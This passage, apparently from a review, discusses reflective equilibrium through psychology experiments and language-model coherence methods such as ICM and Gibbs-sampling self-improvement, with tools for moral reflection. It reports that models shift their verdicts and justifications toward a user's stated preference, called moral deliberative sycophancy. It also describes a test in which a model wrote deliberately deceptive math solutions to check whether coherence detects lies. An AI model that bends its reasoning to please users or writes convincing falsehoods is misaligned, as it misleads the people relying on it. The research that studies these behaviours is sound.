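Taking more time might reduce the bias. In Engel and Glöckner's first two experiments, the half of the students who took longest over their predictions showed no significant bias. But the students chose how long to take, so those who were already less biased may have taken longer because they found the prediction harder. More time could also have the opposite effect. Scharf, Forst and colleagues, in *Cognitive and Cue-Related Determinants for the Existence and Strength of Coherence Shifts*, a 2026 conference presentation, discuss a model of decision-making in which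 deliberation makes the shifts larger. If this is right, a program that only encourages people to think longer about a dilemma could make them more one-sided.

Coherence effects can also disappear on their own, as they did after a while in a 2008 study by Simon and colleagues cited by Engel and Glöckner. A person who reaches equilibrium in one sitting might therefore find, on returning to the question later, that their judgments and principles no longer agree as well.

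### One counterexample to a principle

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether a judgment about one case can change people's belief in a general moral principle, whereas the libel and theft cases test how people weigh arguments about a particular decision. The principle was that, in life-or-death situations, one should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. Most people strongly agree with this principle, which is close to *Most lives* in the trolley examples. The counterexample was the transplant dilemma, in which someone could kill one person and use the organs to save five dying patients. Almost everyone judges the killing wrong.

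Participants recruited online judged six short stories. The last story was the transplant dilemma for one group and a story unrelated to morality for a control group. Both groups then marked their agreement with the principle on an unnumbered slider, which made it hard to remember and repeat an answer. About six hours later, those who came back rated the principle again. In a second experiment, some participants rated the principle only in the later session.

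| When participants rated the principle | Experiment 1: difference between groups, in standard deviations | Experiment 2: chance that a random control participant agreed more than a random transplant participant |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the stories | 0.79 | 82% |
| Six hours later, after an earlier rating | 0.59 | 80% |
| Six hours later only | Not tested | 67% |

If the dilemma made no difference, the figures in the last column would be about 50%. The delay makes it less likely that participants were just upset by the story or trying to please the experimenters. The participants in the last row are especially informative because they weren't asked about the principle when they read the dilemma, so they had no earlier rating to stay consistent with. They still agreed with the principle less that evening. Horne and colleagues infer that people revise principles spontaneously when a case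 conflicts with them. The comparison in the last row involved only 53 people, so it needs a larger test.

Horne and colleagues' participants showed one half of reflective equilibrium, in which a firm judgment about a case leads someone to change a principle. They lowered their agreement with the principle by degrees, whereas in AGM a person has to give up either the principle or the judgment. The program in Freivogel's trolley example instead gives up a verdict to keep a simple principle. That comparison is limited because the experiment offered participants no unifying theory to adopt and did not test whether their verdict on the transplant would change as well.

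The experiment has other limits. Nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, so the revision is inferred from the difference between groups. Only about a third of the participants returned for the second session, although their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who dropped out. Horne and colleagues also concede that some participants may not have thought of killing an innocent person as one of the "means necessary". For them, the dilemma may have shown what the principle implied without changing their moral view. Noticing such an implication would still count as progress in reflection, but it is not quite giving up a belief.

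Horne and colleagues suggest that a dilemma succeeds where an argument from someone else often fails because it sets one of a person's own judgments against one of their own principles. People tend to dismiss or reinterpret outside evidence against their moral convictions. Horne and colleagues add that someone with a strong enough conviction might still escape the dilemma by denying that the principle applies to the case. People who have defended a position in public seem especially likely to do this.

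### When moral views change factual ones

In *Deontological Coherence* (2016), a review of research on moral judgment, Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell proposed that the mechanism behind the Quest results also drives everyday moral reasoning. On their account, people reason about moral questions much as they reason about rules and regulations, using ideas of what is required, permitted or forbidden. Duties and rights, which "deontological" refers to, act as soft constraints alongside consequences and beliefs about the facts. People settle on the judgment that best fits all of these, and some of their other beliefs change to fit it.

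The proposal offers a single explanation for findings that psychologists had attributed to different biases. In this account, emotion interacts with beliefs, values and principles, partly below the level of awareness, rather than driving moral judgment by itself (Holyoak and Powell, 2019, *Moral judgment as reasoning by constraint satisfaction*).

A framework this broad is hard to refute. If a moral judgment and a belief change together, the network has a link between them, and if they don't, the link is weak or absent. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one element and check whether a specific other element changes too. Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto did this in *What Dilemma?* (2013). They argued that people often escape a moral dilemma by changing their minds about the facts. In both trolley-like and real-world dilemmas, the more people thought an act was wrong in itself,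 the less good and the more harm they expected it to do.

A correlation like this could arise because people who expect an act to do harm come to think it is wrong. Liu and Ditto therefore asked people to read an essay arguing that capital punishment is inherently moral or inherently immoral. The essays didn't mention its costs or benefits, but they changed what readers believed about them. Thagard's network for the Bernardo case likewise rejects evidence of deterrence because the evidence conflicts with a moral conviction. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto compare such effects with experiments on cognitive dissonance, where people's behavior changed their attitudes instead of the other way round.

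These results are a problem for wide reflective equilibrium, which needs background theories with independent support. If someone's view of whether executions deter murder already depends on their view of whether executions are wrong, the fit between the two adds little support to either. The person is still likely to count it as support, because the two beliefs seem independent.

### The order of the cases

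Schwitzgebel and Cushman used trolley cases to test whether a seemingly irrelevant factor, the order in which people read moral scenarios, can affect the principles they endorse. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they presented pairs of scenarios in different orders to more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and to two larger comparison groups, other academics and non-academics. The scenarios concerned three distinctions: harm as a means versus harm as a side effect, action versus omission, and good versus bad moral luck. They then asked participants about the general principles behind these distinctions.

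The order of the trolley cases affects how people judge switching the trolley more than how they judge pushing the man. People who consider the push first usually condemn it, and then tend to judge the switch more harshly, to be consistent. People who consider the switch first tend to approve of it, but most still condemn the push. Judgments of the two cases are therefore more similar when the push comes first.

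All three groups showed order effects of similar size, so training in philosophy did not visibly reduce them. The order of the scenarios also substantially changed which principles the philosophers endorsed afterward. Philosophers who had just judged the trolley cases alike were less likely to say that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. They adjusted a principle to fit their judgments, as reflective equilibrium recommends, but the arbitrary order of the scenarios had helped produce those judgments.

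In a 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to remove order effects. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about variants of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who reported having a stable opinion on the issue before the study or being experts on it.

People therefore show some of the same order dependence as Thagard and Verbeurgt's incremental algorithm and Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents. But the experiments do not show that people can never recover from it, since the delay in a survey is much shorter than the months of reflection and criticism that philosophers have in mind when they recommend reflective equilibrium.

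Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, point out that the order in which a court hears evidence shouldn't bias its judgment. They vary both the order and whether people make a provisional assessment of the facts. As the title indicates, they favor letting the defendant speak last.

### Reflection or rationalization?

These experiments can be read as showing that people already practice a rough form of reflective equilibrium, in which they notice conflicts, adjust principles to fit cases and organize scattered opinions into a coherent view. The counterexample experiment supports this reading best, because a relevant case triggered the change, which lasted for hours. The Quest students' earlier opinions about regulating the internet also somewhat influenced their final positions.

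The other reading is that people often adjust their beliefs to fit a conclusion they have reached for other reasons. The experiments on roles and on order favor this reading, because being assigned to the prosecution is not evidence of guilt, and the order in which a survey presents pushing a man and switching a trolley does not affect how similar the two acts are.

Goodman's method allows people to revise a premise because of a conclusion, so doing so isn't in itself a sign of rationalization. It is more suspicious when an irrelevant influence determines which beliefs they revise, or when they treat the adjusted beliefs as independent support for the conclusion. The latter would help explain why the Quest students were so confident about a case that split them almost evenly.

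Each reading may be right about some changes of mind, but a person's final beliefs don't show which process produced them. A philosopher who rejects a principle after comparing cases carefully and one who rejects it because of the order in which the cases appeared can end up with the same consistent beliefs. The 2021 model would give them the same score if they also had the same initial commitments. Greater coherence alone is therefore weak evidence that people have reflected well.

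An experiment could tell the two processes apart by giving people different reasons to change their views and then taking those reasons away. Participants would first rate a set of moral principles, verdicts and factual claims, along with their confidence in each. Some weeks later, the researchers would randomly assign them to one of three groups. The first would receive a relevant consideration, such as a counterexample that depends on a factual claim. The second would receive an irrelevant influence, such as an assigned side or a particular order of cases. The third would only rate everything again, because people's answers vary somewhat even without an intervention.

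| Test | Expected result if people respond to reasons | Expected result if people rationalize |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the relevant consideration with the irrelevant push | Only the relevant consideration has a lasting effect | Both have similar effects |
| Tell participants that the factual claim was false | Beliefs that changed because of it change back | Most of the new beliefs remain |
| Put a firm belief in conflict with a weak one | The weak belief gives way, whichever came first | The belief that conflicts with the favored conclusion gives way, even if it was the firmer one |

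Different participants should rate the arguments at different moments, so that nobody has to declare a leaning first. This would fix the weakness in the interim ratings of the Quest study. The groups should also be larger than in most of this research. A simple comparison needs about 64 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The third Quest experiment had 32, and the groups in the later session of the counterexample experiments had fewer than 40.

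Withdrawing the factual claim is the most informative of the three tests because a network that has settled on one side can stay there after the input that moved it is removed, which a careful reasoner should not do. This can happen because the beliefs that changed now reinforce each other. The trolley network's result also depended on its earlier state, since a high starting activation for *Most lives* was enough to reverse the final verdict on all four statements.

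## Language models that revise their own answers for coherence

A language model learns from text by many people, and it can pick up contradictions that none of them held. Suppose three authors write about the footbridge case. Each accepts two of the sentences *Most lives*, *Don't push* and *Forced choice* and rejects the third, and each rejects a different one. Each author is consistent, but every sentence has two supporters. A model that adopts the majority view on each sentence will accept all three, which contradict each other. Social choice theorists call this a discursive dilemma.

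Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, tested whether language models pick up contradictions from groups of authors who are each consistent. They simulated such groups, giving each author a view about how to rank some items, and trained small models on the texts these authors produced in an artificial language. A model's confidence in a sentence roughly matched the share of authors who accepted it. Its contradictions were about as frequent and severe as those in the group's combined views.

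Betz and Richardson then had each model revise its beliefs by a procedure inspired by reflective equilibrium. The model wrote texts that spelled out the consequences of a few sentences it rated as true, trained on those texts, and repeated the process. Contradictions fell substantially, and the beliefs eventually stopped drifting. Models that were more coherent at the start changed less. In a follow-up, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) found that this self-training also gradually brings a model's degrees of belief into line with the laws of probability.

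These models could only rank items in an invented language, and Betz and Richardson left open whether large models would improve in the same way. Kassner and colleagues instead added components around a language model, in systems including BeliefBank and REFLEX, so that the expanded system would give consistent answers. Newer methods rely mainly on the probabilities that a large pretrained model, trained only to predict text, already assigns to possible answers.

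### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a list of claims, such as "this solution to the math problem is correct", and no answer key. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for the true-or-false labels D with the highest score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability. To calculate it, the program hides each label in turn, uses the pretrained model to compute that label's probability given all the others, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts violations of simple rules, such as the rule that two different answers to one problem can't both be correct. The number α sets the balance between the two.

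Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and a similar pair comparing cheating on software tests with writing correct code. The rules require exactly one true claim in each pair, so they allow both a labeling that favors honesty and correct code and its opposite. Swapping the accepted and rejected statements in Thagard's networks also never changes the score. In Wen and colleagues' example, the pretrained model breaks the tie because it has learned from human writing what people usually call harmless.

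Checking every labeling would take too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give a few claims (typically eight) random labels, and repair any violations of the rules.
2. Pick a claim, labeled or not, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the other labels.
3. If the new label breaks a rule, try the permitted labels for the two claims involved and keep the combination with the highest score.
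4. Keep the result if U rises. If U falls by d, keep it anyway with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

The last step lets the search leave a local optimum early on, which the greedy algorithm for constraint satisfaction can't do. The search can also correct its initial labels later. Even when all of those labels were wrong, accuracy on one test fell only moderately.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the labels that ICM found and compared them with models trained on labels from people or from an answer key:

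| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human annotators) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (answer key) |

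On the last task, human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so the method can bring out abilities that people couldn't have taught the model. Wen and colleagues also used ICM labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it did as well as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding.

Three of the four tasks have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. The exception is the third task, which is the closest to ethics. Its "correct" reply is the one that most of four annotators preferred. The 68% therefore measures agreement with a majority, and a better moral judge would score lower if that majority were wrong about what is harmless.

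### Coherence as joint probability

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, propose a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, …, aₙ to n questions as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

If the probabilities obey the usual laws, this sum is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers, and the order of the questions does not affect it. With the sign reversed, it is the number of bits needed to write the answers in the most efficient code, so coherent answers can be compressed. ICM uses a similar quantity, in which each answer depends on all the others, not just the earlier ones.

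The reasoner from Dellsén's model had a credence of 0.40 in *Most lives*, 0.35 in *Side effects* and 0.25 in *No killing*, and each theory answered both trolley questions. Under this definition, the most coherent pair of answers is the one that *Most lives* gives, with χ = log₂ 0.40 ≈ −1.32. For someone whose credences obey the laws of probability, maximizing coherence means accepting the most probable comprehensive theory.

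A language model can give countless answers to each question, so nobody can compare all the combinations. Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method that changes one answer at a time:

1. Write a first answer to every question.
2. Pick one question at random.
3. Show the model all the other questions with their current answers, and have it answer the chosen question again.
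4. Replace the old answer with the new one, and return to step 2.

Suppose the trolley reasoner currently holds the two answers of *No killing*. If step 2 picks the switch, then given *Don't push*, they have a 0.35/0.60, or 58%, chance of approving of switching. If they do approve and step 2 then picks the footbridge, then given *Switch*, they have a 0.40/0.75, or 53%, chance of dropping *Don't push*.

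A setting called β controls how strongly the procedure prefers probable answers. In step 3, it raises each probability to the power β and rescales them to add up to 1. This gives the share of time that the reasoner spends on each theory in the long run:

| β | Most lives | Side effects | No killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 5 | 62% | 32% | 6% |
| 20 | 94% | 6% | Less than 0.1% |

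Qiu and colleagues prove that the long-run shares are proportional to 2^(βχ), provided that no group of answer sets can trap the procedure. This condition would fail if the reasoner had no credence in *Side effects*. *Most lives* and *No killing* differ on both questions, so no single change would lead from one to the other, and the reasoner would stay with whichever they started with. A tiny credence in *Side effects* would satisfy the condition, but switching might take an impractically long time, especially at a high β.

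The proof also assumes that the order of the questions doesn't affect the probabilities. Real language models meet this assumption only approximately, because rearranging the examples in a prompt changes their answers.

Where the theorem applies, the first answers eventually stop mattering, a kind of intrapersonal convergence that the 2021 optimization model lacks. Two runs can still stop at different answers, because the theorem fixes only how often each set of answers comes up. The procedure also has no equivalent of faithfulness, so it gives no weight to the reasoner's initial views.

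### What the main theorem guarantees

To study whether coherent answers are correct, which the convergence result does not address, Qiu and colleagues consider someone who knows the right answers to N questions, drawn at random from a larger set, and wants to answer the rest. This person chooses the complete set of answers that scores best on the known questions after subtracting a penalty for the number of bits needed to describe that set. The number of bits depends on a prior, which assigns a probability to every complete set of answers.

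The main theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy, which is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, roughly the number of extra bits needed to encode the answers when using the wrong prior. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the best available approximation to that process because it has learned from the largest sample.

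The theorem holds only for extremely unlucky cases, in which the accepted chance of failure, δ, is so small that log₂(1/δ) far exceeds the length of the description. Qiu and colleagues add that a method with the best worst-case guarantee can still do worse than others in typical cases, and they have not compared the one they study with alternatives.

A simpler result in the same paper shows how much the guarantee depends on known answers. If the correct answers take L bits to describe under the prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

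accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(4L + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

Suppose L is 100 and δ is 0.05. With 10,000 known answers, accuracy is at least 80%. With 400, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula gives no useful lower bound on accuracy.

In ethics, N would be the number of questions with agreed answers, such as whether slavery is wrong. These are not a random sample of moral questions, since people agree about them partly because they are easier than the cases that call for reflection.

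In practice, methods like ICM use no known answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model supplies them indirectly, because it has already learned from a lot of accurate text. They give only an informal argument for this conjecture, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Tests on mathematics

Qiu and colleagues tried the procedure on grade-school math problems with a Llama model of about a billion parameters. They ran it 100 times at each of four settings, with 100 questions per run and 40 rounds of resampling. Accuracy on 200 questions that the procedure never used rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%.

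The developer reports 44% for the same model on this benchmark, though with different prompts. The procedure may therefore have mostly recovered an ability the model already had. Wen and colleagues interpret their own results the same way. In early runs, when the model was given only its latest answers, it sometimes produced only a narrow range of coherent but poor answers. Qiu and colleagues reduced this problem by generating about half of the new answers from the initial context. This works a little like faithfulness, since it keeps the process near its starting point.

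In a second experiment, a very small model judged solutions to harder problems. GPT-5 had written some solutions honestly and others under instructions to be wrong but convincing. When the small model rated the solutions directly, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. Qiu and colleagues then measured how much more probable each group of about five related solutions became when the model considered them together. The honest solutions scored higher on this measure.

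They conclude that a liar can make one answer plausible, but that plausibility across many related answers amounts to telling the truth. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that false solutions written on request fit together less well than honest ones. A practiced liar might write false solutions that fit together better, and the proofs about witnesses show that no measure of coherence always tracks truth.

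### The link to reflective equilibrium

Qiu and colleagues present philosophical work on reflective equilibrium as a description of where coherence optimization could lead. Their clearest example is debate, in which two copies of a model argue for and against a claim and keep revising their arguments in response to each other. This is Gibbs sampling with two questions, "Why is the claim correct?" and "Why is it incorrect?" They call the most coherent pair of arguments a reflective equilibrium between the two positions, because each already addresses the other. Their ideal is to extend the search to every question a model can answer.

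The procedure only partly resembles the 2021 model. Description length partly captures systematicity, because answers that follow from a few general patterns take fewer bits. But the procedure has no separate theory, and a principle is just one more answer, as in Thagard's networks. The commitments that shape the result come from the training text, so a person who used the procedure would learn which views fit together according to the model, and these might be far from their own.

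The reliance on training text does let Qiu and colleagues answer the objection that a false view can be perfectly coherent. They argue that most such views contradict what the model has learned, and so score badly. The random killer's views, which the other formal models can't exclude, would probably score badly too, because few people write in favor of killing at random.

But a view can be rare in the training text without being wrong. A model trained only on the writings of a slaveholding society might give a defense of slavery a high score. Qiu and colleagues suggest that such ideologies usually fail eventually because they conflict with new ideas, such as universal human rights. But a defender of slavery could also resolve the conflict by denying that the rights are universal. Qiu and colleagues accept that the method can settle on a false equilibrium if the truth doesn't score better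 than a typical set of answers under the prior. They also leave open whether there is a single best equilibrium.

### When the most coherent answers are the wrong ones

The methods search for whatever pattern makes answers easiest to predict, which may not be the one the user has in mind. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. The methods could fail in the same way for someone with unusual but considered moral views.

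ICM can also settle on a pattern that is easy to predict but useless. Without the logical rules, it almost always gave every pair of replies in the helpfulness task the same label.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for patterns that a model's labels might follow instead of truth. They included a method that repeatedly relabels claims using its own previous labels as examples, which uses less compute than ICM, but they didn't test ICM. In one test, the models had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. With nearly every method, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers added a note that some character agreed with one of two solutions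 to a math problem.

They also mixed solutions to math problems with political value judgments. A good method should be confident about the math and noncommittal about the values. Every method that worked without an answer key for the task was about equally confident about both. A user who asked such a system a disputed moral question could not tell from its confidence that the question differs from arithmetic.

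Revising answers for coherence can also spread a style from a few answers to the rest. Qiu and colleagues ran 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling on 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. The scientific answers gradually took on the tone of the emotional ones, until the model called photosynthesis "a sacred invitation". The researchers chose this example because it shows the effect most clearly, and two other trials gave less consistent results. If moral answers behave the same way, a set of judgments could become more uniform without any argument for the change.

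### Judgments that change with the order of the conversation

*Reeq* (2025), by Ma and colleagues, applies reflective equilibrium to ethical advice. It looks for inconsistent suggestions from a language model and tries to repair them, with a reported repair rate of 80.1%. That rate alone doesn't show that the model kept the better suggestion.

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) test only whether models' verdicts are stable, because ethics has no agreed set of correct answers to check them against. They used 200 dilemmas without an obvious answer, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI system might face. Each included one consideration for an action and one against it. They simulated 48,000 conversations with four leading models of early 2026, changing details that shouldn't affect the verdict. One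 of the four, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also rated every final answer, including its own, from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). In a sample, its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time.

| Change to the conversation | Effect on the final judgment |
|---|---|
| The user adds something irrelevant, such as a remark about the weather | None of the models changed its judgment |
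| The user says which option they prefer | Three models moved towards the user by 2% to 6.5% of the scale on average; Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant effect |
| The two considerations come in the opposite order | The verdict flipped in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model |
| The considerations come in two messages instead of one | The verdict flipped in 10% to 24% of cases |

No model was stable under all of these changes. When the considerations came in separate messages, all four models tended to favor the one that came last. Some of the flips may be noise, because these systems can answer the same prompt differently even at their most predictable setting, and Tennant and colleagues couldn't afford repeated runs. But noise wouldn't explain why the later consideration had the advantage.

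The models' justifications changed along with their verdicts. After a user stated a preference, the models more often used language that seemed designed to excuse the preferred choice. Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy. Similarly, the students in the libel case changed their view of the arguments to fit their emerging verdict. A reader therefore cannot tell from a model's reasons alone whether it would have defended the opposite view just as readily.

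Unstable judgments are a problem for any method that starts from them. Suppose a program collects ten moral judgments from a model, and each has a 13% to 22% chance of flipping if the considerations come in the opposite order. If the flips are independent, two runs with opposite orders will start from the same ten judgments only 8% to 25% of the time. The 2021 model rewards faithfulness to the starting judgments, so it would favor keeping even those that resulted from the order of the considerations. In Freivogel's trolley example, adding one obvious consequence to the starting list reversed the verdict on *Switch*.

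Gibbs sampling avoids part of this problem because its first answers eventually stop affecting the results. But if each question presents the considerations in a fixed order, that order also affects every new answer, so running the procedure for longer won't remove the bias.

A program could ask each question in both orders and require the same verdict. ICM could include this as one of its logical rules. The model would then be consistent on those questions, but the rule doesn't determine which verdict to keep. Alternatively, the program could start only from judgments that stay the same in both orders, much as Rawls excluded judgments people make when frightened or upset. That would remove some of the accidents, but it would also leave out many of the hard cases people want help with.

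## Tools that help people reflect on their moral views

People who bring a hard case to a reflection tool want help with their own views, so the tool has to start from what they think. The coherence algorithms that Qiu and colleagues describe instead make a language model's answers fit together. A reflection tool has to do six things, each of which requires part of the formal models.

| Step | Formal component | What exists |
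|---|---|---|
| Elicit judgments | Initial commitments, ideally with a strength for each | Working systems for groups |
| Propose principles | A pool of candidate principles and a measure of systematicity | Optional AI assistants in group tools |
| Work out what each principle implies | A dialectical structure and its closures | Users do it by hand in one group tool; researchers have tested language models on related tasks |
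| Show conflicts | A consistency check | Working systems for groups |
| Choose a repair | A list of minimal repairs, and a ranking or score | Group members discuss and vote; automatic choice exists only in simulations |
| Record the result | The initial commitments and a history of changes | Edit histories in group tools |

Few such tools exist, and no published system appears to guide one person through all six steps on a moral question. The closest working systems help groups write rules for themselves.

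### Tools for groups that write rules

*PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where a group writes rules and tests them on cases. For each case, users say whether the current rule allows it and, separately, whether they think the group should allow it. If the majority's view differs from what the rule implies, the site displays an alert. The alert recommends editing the rule and never suggests reconsidering the votes, whereas reflective equilibrium involves adjusting both rules and judgments about cases.

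Kuo and colleagues tested the site with 68 students in two university classes, who spent three days writing rules about using AI in their coursework. Within each class, the researchers randomly assigned students to the full site or a version without the case features.

| | Rules written | Rules with majority support |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1, full site | 19 | 14 (74%) |
| Class 1, no case features | 31 | 7 (23%) |
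| Class 2, full site | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| Class 2, no case features | 19 | 7 (37%) |

The effect was less uniform than the percentages suggest. In the second class, both groups wrote about the same number of popular rules, but the group without case features wrote more unpopular ones. That group's version of the site also lacked the AI assistants, which may explain part of the difference. Students from outside the classes saw no significant difference in the quality of the rules, so the study is evidence that cases help a group agree, but not that they lead to better rules.

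A person reflecting alone has no one else to supply awkward cases, so a program has to generate them. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) does this for online communities writing instructions for a chatbot. A language model looks for phrases in the instructions that are ambiguous, too narrow or likely to have unwanted effects on the community. The system then writes a message that should expose the problem, runs the bot on it, and discards the case if the reply doesn't show the problem.

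In a blind comparison, 90 people each rated five of these targeted cases and five ordinary test cases. The targeted cases scored higher on revealing ways to improve the instructions (4.1 against 3.5) and on whether people might disagree about the bot's reply (3.9 against 3.2). In a five-day trial without a comparison group, 31 people in six communities saved 800 cases. Botender reruns the saved cases whenever someone edits the instructions, so people can see whether fixing one case has spoiled another. A moral reflection tool could do the same with a user's past verdicts.

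### A session about keeping secrets

Suppose a user wants to know when to reveal a friend's secret. The tool offers two principles:

- **Silence:** never reveal what a friend told you in confidence.
- **Serious harm:** reveal a friend's secret if that would spare someone serious harm, and otherwise keep it.

It then presents four cases:

| The friend's secret | User's verdict | Silence | Serious harm |
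|---|---|---|---|
| *Affair:* the friend is cheating on their partner | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| *Illness:* the friend is ill and hasn't told their adult children | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| *Pilot:* the friend flies passenger planes and has blackouts | Tell | **Keep** | Tell |
| *Savings:* the friend is gambling away savings they share with their spouse | Keep | Keep | **Tell** |

Each principle conflicts with one verdict. In the 2021 model with Freivogel's weights, the two principles tie for the best theory at 0.961, so the program picks one at random. If it picks *Silence*, the user ends up keeping quiet about the pilot, and if it picks *Serious harm*, they end up telling the friend's spouse about the gambling. Both results are full equilibrium states with a score of 0.997. The user is probably far surer about the pilot than about the gambling, but the model doesn't account for such differences.

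The tool's design can influence the user at every step:

| Step | Choice in the design | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit judgments | Order of the cases | Judging *Pilot* first may make the user readier to tell in *Savings*, since order affects people's moral judgments |
| Elicit judgments | Wording of a case | "Money trouble" sounds less harmful than "gambling away savings" |
| Elicit judgments | Selection of cases | With a second case like *Savings* in place of *Illness*, *Serious harm* conflicts with two verdicts and the program picks *Silence* |
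| Propose principles | Wording of a principle | "Danger to life or health" instead of "serious harm" would avoid the conflict over *Savings* |
| Work out implications | Whether losing one's savings counts as serious harm | If it doesn't, *Serious harm* fits all four verdicts and the program adopts it without any repair |
| Show conflicts | Order of the conflicts | A user who sees the conflict over *Pilot* first may drop *Silence*, then feel pressed to accept the only principle left |
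| Choose a repair | Weights | If the verdict on *Pilot* counts double, *Serious harm* wins and the user gives up their verdict on *Savings* |
| Choose a repair | Order of the options | The user may take whichever repair appears first |
| Record the result | Starting point for the next session | If the next session starts from the revised verdicts, faithfulness protects a change that the tool may have caused |

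Rewording *Serious harm* to cover only danger to life or health would keep all four verdicts and score a perfect 1. The 2021 model can't find this repair because its pool is fixed, but a language model could suggest it. The user would still have to decide whether financial ruin matters less than injury, and they might skip that question after seeing a perfect score.

### How well language models propose and apply principles

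To propose a principle, a tool has to infer what would best explain a set of verdicts. Philosophers call this abduction, and *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) describes it as a part of moral reasoning that work on AI moral assistants has overlooked. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) includes a prompt for a similar task. It gives a language model a principle and the comparisons that the principle gets right and wrong. The model must write a more precise version, within a word limit, that corrects the errors and keeps the successes. The prompt treats the recorded verdicts as true, so again only the principle can change.

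There is less evidence on whether models can work out what a principle implies. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on arguments from three encyclopedia articles about consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. The models had to find either the conclusion that followed from given premises or the premises behind a given conclusion. They scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong and missing answers. Every model did worse at finding conclusions than premises.

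Much of the shortfall came from the format. For example, models often listed several conclusions when only one counted as correct. In follow-up tests, five models, including some newer ones, scored 0.65 to 0.68 with the prompts that worked best for each. Those scores are biased upward because Kierans and colleagues picked the best prompts after seeing the results. With the same instructions for all five, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

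These scores are weak evidence of how a model would handle a user's own principle. The models often did as well or better without the source text, probably because their training had already covered these famous arguments. Kierans and colleagues point out that reconstructing an argument doesn't show that a model can apply a theory to a new case. They also have no human scores for comparison, and the grading model's scores agreed only moderately with a human grader's. Their position paper, *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026), found only a few benchmarks that test whether models can apply principles, and the results are hard to compare because each benchmark uses its own norms.

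Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models:

| What the papers test | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Verdicts on cases | 68 |
| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Whether a user can steer the model towards another moral outlook | 13 |
| Whether the model notices that it needs more information | 3 |
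| Whether the model's stated reasons really produced its verdict | 0 |

A reflection tool depends most on the abilities in the lower rows of the table. It has to apply the user's principles even where the model's training favors different ones, and its explanations are useless if they don't match how it reached its answer. In almost all the papers, the researchers have already picked out the morally relevant facts of each case. A real user might not mention a fact such as the gambler's spouse being about to retire, so a good tool would ask about relevant facts the user has left out.

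### Training a model by wide reflective equilibrium

A tool that runs on a language model also inherits the moral outlook its developers trained into it. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a written list of principles, called the constitution, and is then trained on the results. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that this training already resembles wide reflective equilibrium, and that developers could justify the results better if they followed that process more closely.

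| Part of wide equilibrium | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|
| Initial judgments | Raw text from the internet and books |
| Considered judgments | People's rankings of answers, and selected examples of good answers |
| Principles | The constitution, and the general habits the model learns |
| Background theories | Ethical theories, law and science, but also the constitution and the program that scores answers during training |

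The constitution appears in two rows, which is a weakness in the mapping, because a constitution can't independently test itself.

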